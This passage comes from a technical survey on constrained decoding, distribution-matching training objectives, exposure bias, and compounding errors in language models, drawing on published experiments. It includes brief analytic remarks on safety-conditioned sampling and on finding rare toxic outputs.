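The same problem arises when output must follow a strict format, such as code that has to compile. Grammar-constrained decoding enforces the format by masking. At each step, a parser checks which tokens could still lead to a valid output, and the decoder sets the probability of all the others to zero. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, showed that this distorts the model's distribution, and they derived the exact rule above with "grammatical" in place of "safe". They call the factor $c$ expected future grammaticality. Masking replaces $c$ with 1 whenever it is above zero, so a token that leads to a valid output once in a billion tries gets the same factor as one that always does.

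*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) uses the example of a grammar that accepts only 00000 and the sixteen five-digit binary strings that begin with 1, with a model that gives all strings the same probability. Each of the 17 valid strings should then come up one time in 17. Under masking, however, the first digit is 0 half the time, and only 00000 is valid after a 0, so that string makes up half of the outputs.

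Park and colleagues tried the grammar on Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open-weight language model, with a prompt that asked for a binary string ending in 1. The model complied about 90% of the time without constraints, but only 30% with masking. Most of the drop comes from the first digit, since roughly half of the outputs began with 0 and the grammar then allowed only 00000. The rest probably comes from the last digit. The model can write a 0 in fifth place because it would normally go on to add a 1, but the grammar ends the string there.

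Computing $c$ exactly is intractable for a real language model. A parser can handle the grammar efficiently, but each of the model's predictions depends on every earlier token, so the sum over possible continuations can't be split into smaller sums. Rejection sampling avoids the calculation, but if one output in a million is valid, it needs a million attempts on average to produce a valid one.

Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, learns $c$ from its own outputs. It begins as plain masking, with an estimate of 1 for every permitted prefix. After each output, it works backward from the end and lowers the estimates to account for the probability of the tokens it masked. In the two-token example, if the first output begins with A, the algorithm finds that 0.9 of the probability after A was unsafe. It lowers the estimate for A to 0.1, so the probability of A in the next output is $0.05/(0.05+0.5)$,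 or about 0.09. Once an output has begun with B, the estimate for B falls to 0.9 and the probability of A becomes exactly 0.1. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates never fall below the true $c$ and converge to it.

ASAp can converge slowly. In tests with the language model Mistral-7B, the distribution barely improved on some problems even after 2,000 samples. Its effect on correctness was mixed. ASAp produced correct programs 38% more often than masking on a set of problems about loop invariants (conditions that stay true throughout a program's loop), but 73% less often on string-manipulation problems that both methods could solve. On one problem, ASAp was right in 1,588 samples and masking in 12, while on another ASAp was right in 69 and masking in 363. Slow convergence explains part of this. But even perfect sampling from the conditioned model only reproduces what the original model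 would have written, so it improves correctness only where that model already tends to write correct programs.

*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes masking and ASAp as two settings of one algorithm, which differ in how far they back up after an invalid token. Masking goes back one step, which is fast, while ASAp goes back to the beginning, which is faithful to the target distribution in the long run. The paper's method goes back a random distance, most often to a recent token where the model was uncertain. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that repeatedly revise a sample until its distribution approaches the target.

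### Estimating the factor with a second network

A more general approach is to train a network to predict $c$. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, allow any non-negative score $\phi$ for a whole output and define the target as

$$\sigma(w)\propto p(w)\,\phi(w).$$

In the safe-or-unsafe case, $\phi$ is 1 for safe sequences and 0 for unsafe ones. Setting $\phi=e^{\beta r}$ for a reward $r$ gives the usual target of reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The exact next-token rule now multiplies $p$ by the expected value of $\phi$ over all continuations, which Zhao and colleagues call the optimal twist function. For a yes-or-no property, this function equals $c$ up to a constant.

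One way to learn an approximate twist is FUDGE, which generates outputs with the original model, labels them, and trains a classifier to predict the label from each prefix. Because $c$ at a prefix equals the average of its values after the next token, one can also penalise the network when its estimates break this equality. Both methods resemble how reinforcement learning estimates the value of a state. Zhao and colleagues add a contrastive method, which raises the twist on prefixes from the target distribution and lowers it on prefixes that the current twist makes too likely.

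Using an imperfect twist directly in the next-token rule would bias the outputs. Sequential Monte Carlo corrects for this by generating many outputs in parallel. After each token, it weights every partial output and draws a new set in proportion to the weights, copying promising ones and dropping others. In the two-token example, about 500 of 1,000 partial outputs begin with A. Weights of 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B leave about 100 that begin with A and 900 that begin with B. At the last token, the weight is the true label divided by the earlier estimate. About 10 of the A outputs are safe, with a weight of $1/0.1$ each, and about 810 of the B outputs are safe, with a weight of $1/0.9$ each. The total weights are therefore about 100 for A and 900 for B, which are the correct proportions.

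Now suppose the network had estimated $c$ after A at 0.5 instead of 0.1. More outputs beginning with A would survive the first round, but each safe one would count for less at the end, so the totals would still be in the ratio 1 to 9. A bad estimate wastes samples but doesn't change the distribution that the method approaches as the number of samples grows.

The experiments used small models. One tested finding rare bad behaviour by sampling toxic stories from a model trained on simple children's stories. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts to find a story that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. With the learned twist in the next-token rule, sampling came close to the exact target with orders of magnitude fewer attempts. For a softer version of the toxicity target, the forward KL was 1 to 2, depending on how the researchers trained the twist.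 It was between 7 and 20 when the task was to write 15 tokens leading up to a given continuation. So a network can learn the factor fairly well for a broad property like toxicity, but these networks did much worse when the future condition was an exact piece of text.

### Training on the whole distribution

Another option is to train the generator itself, so that it needs no second network or resampling in use. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, first ask which distribution satisfies the constraint while staying as close as possible to the original model. For a hard constraint the answer is the conditioned model, and a short calculation shows why. On safe outputs, the conditioned model's probability is $p(w)/P(\text{safe})$, so for any distribution $r$ that produces only safe outputs,

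$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p_{\text{safe}})+\ln\frac{1}{P(\text{safe})}.$$

The last term does not depend on $r$, and the other term is zero only if $r$ is the conditioned model. In the two-token example, the conditioned model is $\ln 2\approx0.69$ away from the original, while the model with unsafe second tokens banned is 1.20 away. Both are safe, but the ban changes the model more than safety requires.

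The same framework covers constraints that no single output can satisfy or violate, such as Khalifa and colleagues' example that half of all outputs should mention a female character. The closest distribution then multiplies the probability of each output that has the feature by $e^{\lambda}$, for some constant $\lambda$, and renormalizes. If 20% of the original outputs mention a female character, $e^{\lambda}$ has to be 4, because $0.2\times4$ equals the remaining 0.8. With several such constraints, each has its own constant, and one can fit these constants on a batch of samples.

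This defines the target but gives no quick way to sample from it. Khalifa and colleagues therefore train an autoregressive model to minimise forward KL from the target. They draw whole outputs from another model $q$, weight each by the ratio of its target probability to its probability under $q$, and otherwise apply the ordinary log-likelihood gradient. They start with the original model as $q$ and replace it with the model in training whenever that model has come closer to the target. Updating $q$ matters for rare properties, since almost all of the original model's outputs would have a weight of zero.

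With a yes-or-no constraint, the weight in the first round is 1 for a safe output and 0 for an unsafe one, so the procedure is to generate outputs, discard the unsafe ones and train on the rest with teacher forcing. Of 1,000 outputs in the two-token example, about 50 are safe and begin with A, and about 450 are safe and begin with B. A model trained on these 500 learns to give A a probability of 0.1. There is no need to compute $c$, because selecting whole outputs already builds its effect into the training data.

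Wang, Che and colleagues (2022), in *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better*, applied a related idea to exposure bias. They used the network's output scores to rate whole sequences, and trained the network to give lower ratings to sequences it had generated that did not resemble the data.

### Which per-token losses add up

Teacher forcing on the filtered outputs is a per-token loss, and yet it moves the whole distribution to the right place. The reason is that forward KL over whole sequences splits into next-token forward KLs at the target's prefixes. To derive this, let $p$ now be the target and $q$ the model, and write $\ln(p(w)/q(w))$ as a sum of one log-ratio per token. Averaging each term over outputs from $p$, first over the token with its prefix held fixed and then over the prefixes, gives

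$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\,t}_{p}}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

Exchanging $p$ and $q$ gives the corresponding identity for reverse KL, with prefixes drawn from $q$. The direction of the KL and the source of the prefixes are linked because the same average over whole outputs determines both.

In practice a developer can choose them separately, for example in distillation, where a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's next-token probabilities. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) sets out the four combinations and matches each to an established kind of training.

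| Prefixes from | KL at each prefix | Sum over the sequence | Kind of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Forward | Sequence-level forward KL | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Student | Reverse | Sequence-level reverse KL | On-policy distillation |
| Student | Forward | No sequence-level KL in general | DAgger |
| Teacher | Reverse | No sequence-level KL in general | Offline reinforcement learning |

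In the two-token example, a crossed pairing gives a sum that doesn't equal the sequence-level KL in either direction. Let the conditioned model be the teacher and the original model the student. The forward KL is 0.37 at the first token, $\ln 10\approx2.30$ after A and 0.11 after B. The teacher begins with A a tenth of the time, so the total on its prefixes is $0.37+0.1\times2.30+0.9\times0.11\approx0.69$, which is the sequence-level forward KL of $\ln 2$. The student begins with A half the time, so the total on its prefixes is 1.57. The sequence-level reverse KL is infinite, because the student produces outputs that the teacher never does.

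A crossed loss can still be worth minimising because, like the others, it falls to zero when the student matches the teacher at every prefix. The pairing matters when the student can't match the teacher perfectly, because it then determines which errors count most. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, point out that the chain rule gives no reason to expect matched pairings to be easier to optimise or to produce better models. A matched pairing doesn't remove the misspecification barrier either, since ordinary log loss already uses one.

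The direction of the KL also affects how quickly a student learns a token it hardly ever produces. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the teacher gives each a probability of 0.5 while the student gives one of them only 0.001. The forward-KL gradient on that token's score is the difference between the two probabilities, 0.499. The reverse-KL gradient is only about 0.007 because it includes the student's own probability as a factor. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, prove that the number of updates needed to learn such a token grows at most with the logarithm of $1/q_0$ under forward KL, where $q_0$ is the student's initial probability, but at least roughly as a power of $1/q_0$ under reverse KL. Their proof assumes that each prefix has its own adjustable scores, which avoids the complications of a real network.

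### The part of the gradient that on-policy training drops

On-policy distillation with reverse KL has the right sum, but its usual update does not follow the gradient of that sum. Write $\ell_\theta(s)$ for the reverse KL at prefix $s$ and $d^{\,t}_\theta(s)$ for the probability that the student, with parameters $\theta$, reaches $s$ at step $t$. Both depend on $\theta$, so the product rule gives two terms:

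$$\nabla_\theta\sum_{t,s} d^{\,t}_\theta(s)\,\ell_\theta(s)=\sum_{t,s} d^{\,t}_\theta(s)\,\nabla_\theta\ell_\theta(s)+\sum_{t,s}\ell_\theta(s)\,\nabla_\theta d^{\,t}_\theta(s).$$

The first term improves the student's predictions at the prefixes it reaches. The second changes which prefixes it reaches, steering it away from those where its predictions differ from the teacher's. Developers usually treat the generated prefixes as fixed data and drop the second term, which makes training simpler and less noisy. As Piskorz and colleagues note, the loss then still matches sequence-level reverse KL in value, but the update generally does not.

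Strauss and colleagues show that restoring the second term is equivalent to changing the teacher. Let $K(s,v)$ be the reverse KL between the student's and the teacher's continuations after token $v$. The full gradient at prefix $s$ is the same as if the teacher's next-token probabilities were proportional to

$$p(v\mid s)\,e^{-K(s,v)}.$$

This has the same form as the rule for the conditioned model, and the two coincide in one case. Let the original model in the two-token example be the teacher, and suppose the student is banned from writing unsafe second tokens. After A, the student always writes a safe token, to which the teacher gives a probability of 0.1, so $K=\ln 10$ and $e^{-K}=0.1$. After B, $e^{-K}=0.9$. The full gradient therefore moves the student's first-token probabilities toward 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, which are the conditioned model's probabilities, while the usual update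 moves them toward the teacher's 0.5 and 0.5.

That is a reason to keep the second term, but Strauss and colleagues mostly argue against keeping it. In the example, the student can never match the teacher after A, so avoiding A is sensible. But early in ordinary training, $K$ mostly reflects what the student has not learned yet. The full gradient then favours tokens after which the student's predictions already match the teacher's, even if the teacher gives those tokens very low probability. They call this future agreement bias.

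They demonstrate this with a task in which the student has to go left at every fork of a binary tree. The teacher goes left with probability $1-e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the depth of the tree, but chooses at random after a first turn to the right. The student starts by choosing at random everywhere, so it already matches the teacher exactly on the right-hand branch. At a depth of 10, the teacher is about 22,000 times as likely to go left as right at the first fork. But $K$ is about 39 on the left and zero on the right, so the adjusted teacher is roughly three trillion times as likely to go right as left. Strauss and colleagues prove that, for deep enough trees, one update with the full gradient moves almost all of the student's probability to the right-hand branch, and that recovery takes a number of updates exponential in $L^2$. With the usual update, the student needs only on the order of $L\ln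 L$ updates.

In text, the same bias would favour short or repetitive outputs, which leave little room for the student's and teacher's predictions to differ. The bias can also help if an approach that is easy for the student to copy happens to lead to a correct answer. In the tree, both updates eventually reach the same solution because this student can match the teacher everywhere, but they take different amounts of time.

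A loss's targets and the prefixes where it applies them therefore matter more than whether it is written per token. If the targets come from the ban in the two-token example, a student can match them at every prefix, with zero loss, and still give A a probability of 0.5. If they come from the conditioned model, matching them gives A a probability of 0.1. The choice of prefixes matters most for those the conditioned model rarely produces. If only one output in 1,000 were safe after A, the conditioned model would begin with A about once in 900 outputs, so training on its outputs would give the student very few examples of how to continue safely from there. This gap would be minor if the student always chose its own first token, but a user who can supply the start of the answer can begin with A.

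## Measurements: do language models drift on their own text?

A model drifts if it predicts worse after its own text than after real text. Five studies from 2019 to 2024 disagree on whether language models do this. The language models they tested were GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and other small networks, so their percentages come from models much weaker than current ones.

### Continuing real and model-written text

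In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019; final version 2021) reasoned that if generated prefixes seriously harm a model's output, the model should write much better after a real prefix than after one of its own. They trained a 16-layer transformer on half of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million words, and kept the other half for comparison. Each trial began with 20 tokens of real text, followed by a prefix of 20 to 100 tokens that either continued the article or came from the model. The model then wrote 20 more tokens.

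The researchers scored these last 20 tokens with standard measures such as BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences also occur in reference texts. They divided the score after real prefixes by the score after model-written ones. For the three quality measures, the ratio stayed between 0.998 and 1.004. For one diversity measure, it rose with prefix length, but only from 1.002 to 1.010.

These scores ignore whether the continuation fits what came before it. A second test therefore compared next-token distributions directly. Let $d(s)$ be the distance between the model's distribution and the true one after prefix $s$. The test computes

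$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{model}}\;d(s)}{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{data}}\;d(s)} ,$$

which is 1 if the model predicts equally well after both kinds of prefix. Nobody knows the true distribution of Wikipedia text, so He and colleagues let a 16-layer model stand in for it. They sampled a new training set from this model and trained a 4-layer model on the samples. The small model was a poor copy. On real test articles its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, was 84, against 24 for the large one. Even so, its error was at most about 3% larger after its own prefixes, and the ratio did not grow between 20 and 100 tokens.

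Human raters found little difference either. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated the quality of continuations 0.02 to 0.04 points lower after model-written prefixes, and consistency with the context 0.11 to 0.13 points lower. Neither gap clearly widened with length.

A badly damaged prefix does worsen the scores. When He et al. replaced 30% of a real prefix with random tokens, the BLEU score fell by around 10%, and shuffling the prefix's words nearly doubled the next-token error. But when the model wrote some text after the damaged prefix before scoring began, the penalty shrank as that unscored text got longer. He et al. call this self-recovery and suspect that it keeps errors from accumulating.

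Recovery here means a return to fluent, Wikipedia-like text. In one sample, an air force officer becomes chief flying instructor "at Moth City", a place that probably doesn't exist. The error would not show up in BLEU, and a rater without the real biography might miss it too.

He et al. also point out that a model which ignored earlier words when picking each word would pass their test perfectly. The test doesn't transfer easily to translation. If the reference translation is "It is impossible for us to do that", a model given "It is" can guess much of the rest. Its own valid translation, "We can't just do that", scores far lower, and the difference would look like exposure bias.

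An earlier version of the paper, *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), describes an artificial model that would fail the test. The data consist of the four two-letter strings of A and B, all equally common. The model begins with A 90% of the time, its prediction after A is off by 0.4, and its prediction after B is perfect. Its average error is 0.2 after real first letters and 0.36 after its own, a ratio of 1.8. Tianxing He and colleagues think teacher forcing is unlikely to produce such a model. They reason that if a model predicts better after B, then B was probably more common in training, so the model should also write B more often.

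That argument is reasonable for a model that samples from its own distribution. It is weaker for greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, because a series of individually probable tokens can end in a loop that rarely occurs in real text.

### Adding up the error

Arora and colleagues measured the two losses from imitation learning, $L_{\text{train}}$ on real prefixes and $L_{\text{use}}$ on the model's own, and came to the opposite conclusion. Their main figure is the excess error up to a given length,

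$$\frac{L_{\text{use}}}{L_{\text{train}}}-1 ,$$

which is zero if the model's own prefixes cause no extra error. They tested the version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. A copy of GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned on WikiText-103 stood in for the true distribution. The tested model received 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each and continued them up to a length of 512.

| How the model chose its tokens | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences |
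|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 61% | 90% |
| Beam search with 5 candidates | 70% | 81% |
| Sampling from the model's own probabilities | 39% | 19% |
| Sampling from flatter probabilities (temperature 1.2) | 25% | 16% |
| Sampling from the 100 most probable tokens | 35% | 17% |
| Sampling from the top 94% of the probability | 49% | 22% |
| Human text | – | 3% |

(A graph in the same paper puts greedy decoding at over 70%.)

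Arora and colleagues describe the growth of total error as near-quadratic, which makes it sound larger than it is. If the excess rises linearly to 61% at 500 tokens, doubling the length from 250 to 500 tokens multiplies the total error by about 2.5, compared with 2 if nothing accumulated and 4 if growth were purely quadratic. At 500 tokens, the total is 1.6 times what it would be without accumulation, whereas the worst-case bound from imitation learning allows a factor of 500.

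In the same study, the logarithm of perplexity correlated almost perfectly (0.9997) with error on real prefixes, which is close to true by definition, but only at 0.40 with error per token on the model's own text. GPT-2 has a respectable perplexity of 37.5 on this dataset but still falls into loops. For example, one greedy completion about a naval blockade repeats the same sentence until it reaches the length limit. The correlations compare different lengths of text from a single model, so they show that perplexity doesn't closely track how error builds up along a text. They don't show that two models with the same perplexity can drift by different amounts.

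Sampling at a higher temperature gave the smallest excess error, which is odd because flatter probabilities make the text more erratic and presumably less like the training data. Arora and colleagues suggest that some randomness keeps the model from getting stuck by following the most probable token. If that is right, much of the excess error comes from loops, and distance from the training data doesn't fully explain it. Excess error also tracks text quality only roughly, since beam search had more excess error than greedy decoding but less repetition.

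### How both results can hold

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. A model can return to fluent prose after a poor passage and still predict slightly worse at every step than it would have after real text. Its fluency scores would then stay flat while its total error grew faster than the length of the text. But the next-token test of He and colleagues measures something very close to this excess error, and the numbers still differ widely.

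| | He and colleagues, next-token test | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in for the true distribution | 16-layer Transformer-XL | GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-103 |
| Tested model | 4 layers, trained on the stand-in's samples | GPT-2 with 117 million parameters |
| Longest text | About 120 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Measure of error | Two distances with an upper limit | Forward KL, which has none |
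| Extra error when sampling | 0 to 3% | 39% |

Length explains only some of the gap. If the total excess rises linearly to 39% at 500 tokens, the error at the hundredth token should be about 16% above normal, well over the 3% that He and colleagues found. The choice of measure probably matters too, because with forward KL, a few stretches where the tested model gives expected tokens very low probability can dominate the average.

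A third difference is the tested model's training data. The 4-layer model was trained on samples from its own stand-in. GPT-2 was trained on general web pages, and Arora and colleagues apparently did not fine-tune the copy they tested. Over several hundred tokens, its output may shift from an encyclopedic style toward the kind of text most common in its training data. Under a stand-in tuned to Wikipedia, this shift would register as growing error, although it has little to do with teacher forcing.

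Both stand-ins are also language models trained with teacher forcing, so their predictions after a flawed prefix are guesses too. If a stand-in would continue a loop just as the tested model does, the measured error is zero. So either study could have missed drift that a human reader would notice immediately.

Arora and colleagues object that the earlier study relied on an informal definition of exposure bias, while theirs follows from a formal one. This is true, but a formal definition doesn't make the stand-in more accurate. The evidence favours a small effect for ordinary sampling over a hundred tokens or so. The effect looks considerably larger for greedy decoding over several hundred tokens, though its size depends heavily on the stand-in.

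### Drift or ordinary failure to generalise

Schmidt objected that nobody had separated exposure bias from ordinary held-out performance, and proposed that exposure bias is a failure to generalise, judged by some usually unstated standard other than likelihood. Held-out likelihood depends only on the probability a model gives to the sentences in the test set, so probability given to a good sentence outside that set lowers the score as much as probability given to gibberish.

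His experiments trained the same small recurrent network on a million sentences from novels. With teacher forcing, the loss per sentence was 47.65 on the training text and 53.01 on held-out text. Scheduled sampling, with 1% of the input tokens coming from the model itself, raised the training loss to 48.08 and lowered the held-out loss to 52.90. His own reinforcement-learning method gave 48.06 and 52.87. Regularisation normally has this effect, worsening the fit to the training data and slightly improving the fit to new data, and the gains here are only about 0.2 to 0.3%. In a variant of the network with a summary vector for each sentence, using 1% of the model's own tokens helped slightly, but using 10% made the results worse.

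These numbers support his view that the remedies acted as regularisers, but they can't show whether exposure bias exists, because they are likelihoods. He argued that likelihood doesn't measure the kind of generalisation in dispute, and called for human evaluation instead.

The ratios in the two studies of drift partly address Schmidt's argument, because dividing by the error on real prefixes removes a model's ordinary held-out error. Schmidt could fairly describe whatever error remains as a failure to generalise to unusual prefixes, but that leaves the practical question of how to fix it. A cleaner test would compare two models with the same held-out loss, only one of which had trained on its own output.

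### Translation outside the training domain

*On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang and Sennrich, 2020) tests for exposure bias in translation when the model can make little use of the source sentence. Wang and Sennrich trained transformers to translate German medical text into English and tested them on software manuals, laws, the Koran and film subtitles.

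Two native German speakers judged the translations. An output counted as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. Hallucinations made up 1 to 2% of translations for medical text and 33 to 35% for the other kinds of text. The subtitle "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") was translated as "Do not pass it", and a verse from the Koran became a warning not to drive or use machines.

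To see whether exposure bias contributed, the researchers fine-tuned the models with minimum risk training. The model generates four candidate translations of each source sentence, and training shifts probability toward those closer to the reference. The model therefore learns from its own output and from a score for the whole sentence. Out-of-domain hallucinations fell from 35% to 29% in one model and from 33% to 26% in another, which had a better baseline. In the second model, translation quality rose from 11.2 to 12.0 BLEU outside the medical domain but barely changed within it (58.9 before, 58.8 after), so testing only on medical text would not have shown the improvement.

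A further experiment points to a mechanism for hallucination. Wang and Sennrich took out-of-domain source sentences and compared the probabilities the model gave to each token of the correct translation and of an unrelated medical sentence of the same length. The correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few tokens. After that the two were about equally probable, so nothing in these probabilities would lead a model that had begun the wrong sentence to abandon it. Minimum risk training widened the gap at later tokens. On medical sources the gap was much larger at the start, which makes a hallucination less likely to begin.

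This also helps explain the known puzzle that a more thorough search can produce worse translations. A wide beam keeps improbable openings, and after the first few tokens a hallucination can become more probable than the correct translation. As the beam grew from 1 candidate to 50, hallucinations rose from 27% to 39% with the better baseline, and from 24% to 32% after minimum risk training.

The token-by-token comparison is the strongest evidence here that over-reliance on the prefix is harmful. The drop in hallucinations is harder to interpret, because minimum risk training changes the objective as well as the prefixes, and rewarding overlap with the reference directly encourages output that stays close to the source. About four fifths of the hallucinations also remained. Wang and Sennrich therefore say only that exposure bias is partly responsible.

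### A failure that happens during training

All these studies test whether a model that predicts well after real prefixes does worse after prefixes it generated itself. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) describe a simple task on which teacher forcing fails before the model's own output can affect its predictions.

The task is to find a path in a star-shaped graph, which has several arms leading out from a central node. The prompt lists the connections in random order, then the start (the centre) and the goal (the end of one arm). For example, the connections might be 7→22, 41→63, 7→41 and 22→5, with 7 as the start and 63 as the goal. The correct path is 7, 41, 63. Choosing 41 over 22 requires looking ahead or working backward from 63. Every later node is easy to find, because only one connection leads onward from the node before it.

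Under teacher forcing, the model always sees the correct earlier nodes, so it can predict each later node by looking up a single connection. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions. Once the model has learned the cheat, it learns nothing more about planning from the later nodes. It has to learn the whole backward search from one token, the first node after the start, and it gets no credit there for a partly correct method. If the search takes five steps, each with ten possible operations, only one of 100,000 combinations may give the right answer.

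They trained a small transformer and Mamba, a different kind of network, from scratch, and also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large. Each model trained on up to 200,000 graphs and learned to reproduce the training answers perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, accuracy was about $1/d$ for a graph with $d$ arms, the same as guessing an arm. The researchers then supplied a random first node. In nearly every case the model followed that node's arm to its end, whether or not the goal was there. The exceptions were graphs with many arms, which were hard to train on.

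The probability of a correct answer is $\prod_t(1-e_t)$. With five arms, the error rate $e_t$ is 0.8 at the first choice and roughly zero at every later one, so accuracy is 0.2 however long the arms are, and the failure isn't due to compounding. Training the model on its own prefixes with next-token targets would not obviously help either, since looking up the next connection works just as well on the wrong arm.

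Two changes to training helped. One was to train the models to write the path backward from the goal, which made every step a simple lookup, and even models trained from scratch could then solve the task. The other replaced the answer in the model's input with meaningless placeholder tokens, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. On most graphs, the model could not fit even the training data this way. On some easier graphs it succeeded, and it learned the nodes near the goal first, as one would expect if it had discovered the backward search.

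Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture, without testing it, that the same problem affects stories, because an author may need to settle the backstory before writing the conflict that opens the book. For tasks with a known method, they suggest training on text that spells out the intermediate steps before the first difficult token.

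## Measurements: do errors compound over long tasks?

In the studies of drift, a model could invent a place name and still write good prose afterwards. In a long calculation or programming task, later steps use earlier results, so one mistake can spoil everything after it. But longer tasks also tend to be harder, so a success rate that falls with length doesn't show that errors compound.

### A task with nothing to plan

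In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that gets longer without requiring any new skill. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to a set of five-letter words. In each turn the user names one word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total. If "apple" is 34 and "chair" is −12, the correct replies to those two words are 34 and 22. The model needs no outside knowledge or planning, so the task tests only whether it can repeat the same simple step correctly over many turns.

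The experiment used two families of open-weight models, Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (4 to 27 billion), which had to reply without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost always right in the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones, even though most of the smaller ones could do a single step.

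That result alone would fit a constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn, since $0.955^{15}\approx0.5$. To see whether the rate changes, Sinha and colleagues compared each reply with the model's previous reply instead of the true total. If the model answers 35 to "apple" and then 23 to "chair", the second update counts as correct. Accuracy by this measure still fell as the runs went on.

### Mistakes planted in the history

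The model might get worse because the conversation is longer, or because the conversation now contains the model's own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Both explanations were partly right. After a flawless history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than in the first turn, so length alone lowers accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong replies in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Increasing model size reduced only the effect of length. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a flawless history but still got worse when the history contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better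 at continuing whatever pattern the context shows, including a pattern of wrong answers.

If that is the reason, the result may not fully carry over to mistakes a model makes on its own. A long list of wrong totals is some evidence that the task isn't really addition, but a model's own mistakes may be rarer or look different.

Self-conditioning also can't explain why the first mistake comes so early, because until then the history is correct. If a single mistake counts as failure, the success rate is the same with or without self-conditioning. Self-conditioning matters for tasks where the model can make mistakes and fix them later, such as writing a program and then debugging it.

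Sinha and colleagues looked for it in such tasks by reading annotated records of AI agents' failed runs. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions that require tools such as web search), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation). These figures are rough, because an agent that repeats a failed action may be copying its own history or may just not know what else to try. They also acknowledge that judging individual steps in these tasks is subjective.

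### Reasoning before each answer

Reasoning made a large difference. When Sinha and colleagues let the Qwen3 models think before each reply, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier reply was wrong. They offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the answer right instead of producing the most probable continuation of the text. The models' earlier reasoning is also deleted after each turn, so each new answer depends less on the old ones.

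Ordinary models prompted to write out their steps were still affected by planted mistakes, so extra text before the answer isn't enough to prevent this. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped, but only because the latest total contains everything the next step needs. When asked to recheck the earlier totals, Gemma 3 improved at first but then ran out of context, and the Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

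Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, none of the models tested could reliably add up more than six words at once. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all models from 2025.

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, planted mistakes in other kinds of task. They asked GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to solve a problem after a conversation in which the model appeared to have already answered it incorrectly. On 43 spatial reasoning problems, accuracy fell by an average of 37%. On programming problems, five earlier wrong answers reduced accuracy by 36%, although each model was tested only on problems it had failed on its first try.

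Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the spatial problems also fell, even though it reasons before it answers (here with a limit of 2,048 tokens), so reasoning doesn't always protect a model from a flawed history. This failure differs from the one in the running-total task, where repeating an old total wouldn't answer the next question. On the spatial problems, the model can simply repeat what it appears to have said before. Seven small open-weight models did this on multiple-choice science questions. After ten planted mistakes, at least 75% of their wrong answers matched the planted one, compared with the third expected if they had picked among the three wrong options at random.

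Nam and colleagues also trained three small models on conversations with planted mistakes. The models became much better at ignoring them, but not reliably better at correcting their own wrong answers over several attempts. This is a reason to be cautious about planted-error experiments in general, since a model can learn to ignore earlier mistakes without learning to solve the problem it got wrong.

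Results on natural mistakes are also mixed. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), thinking models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-tuned models on some tasks that reward step-by-step computation, but less often on LogiQA2, a set of logic questions.

### One mistake that never goes away

A mistake can do lasting damage without making new ones more likely. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, one per message, with reasoning switched off. For each record, the model had to write the running count of records, copy a code, add two integers, and flag the code if it had appeared before.

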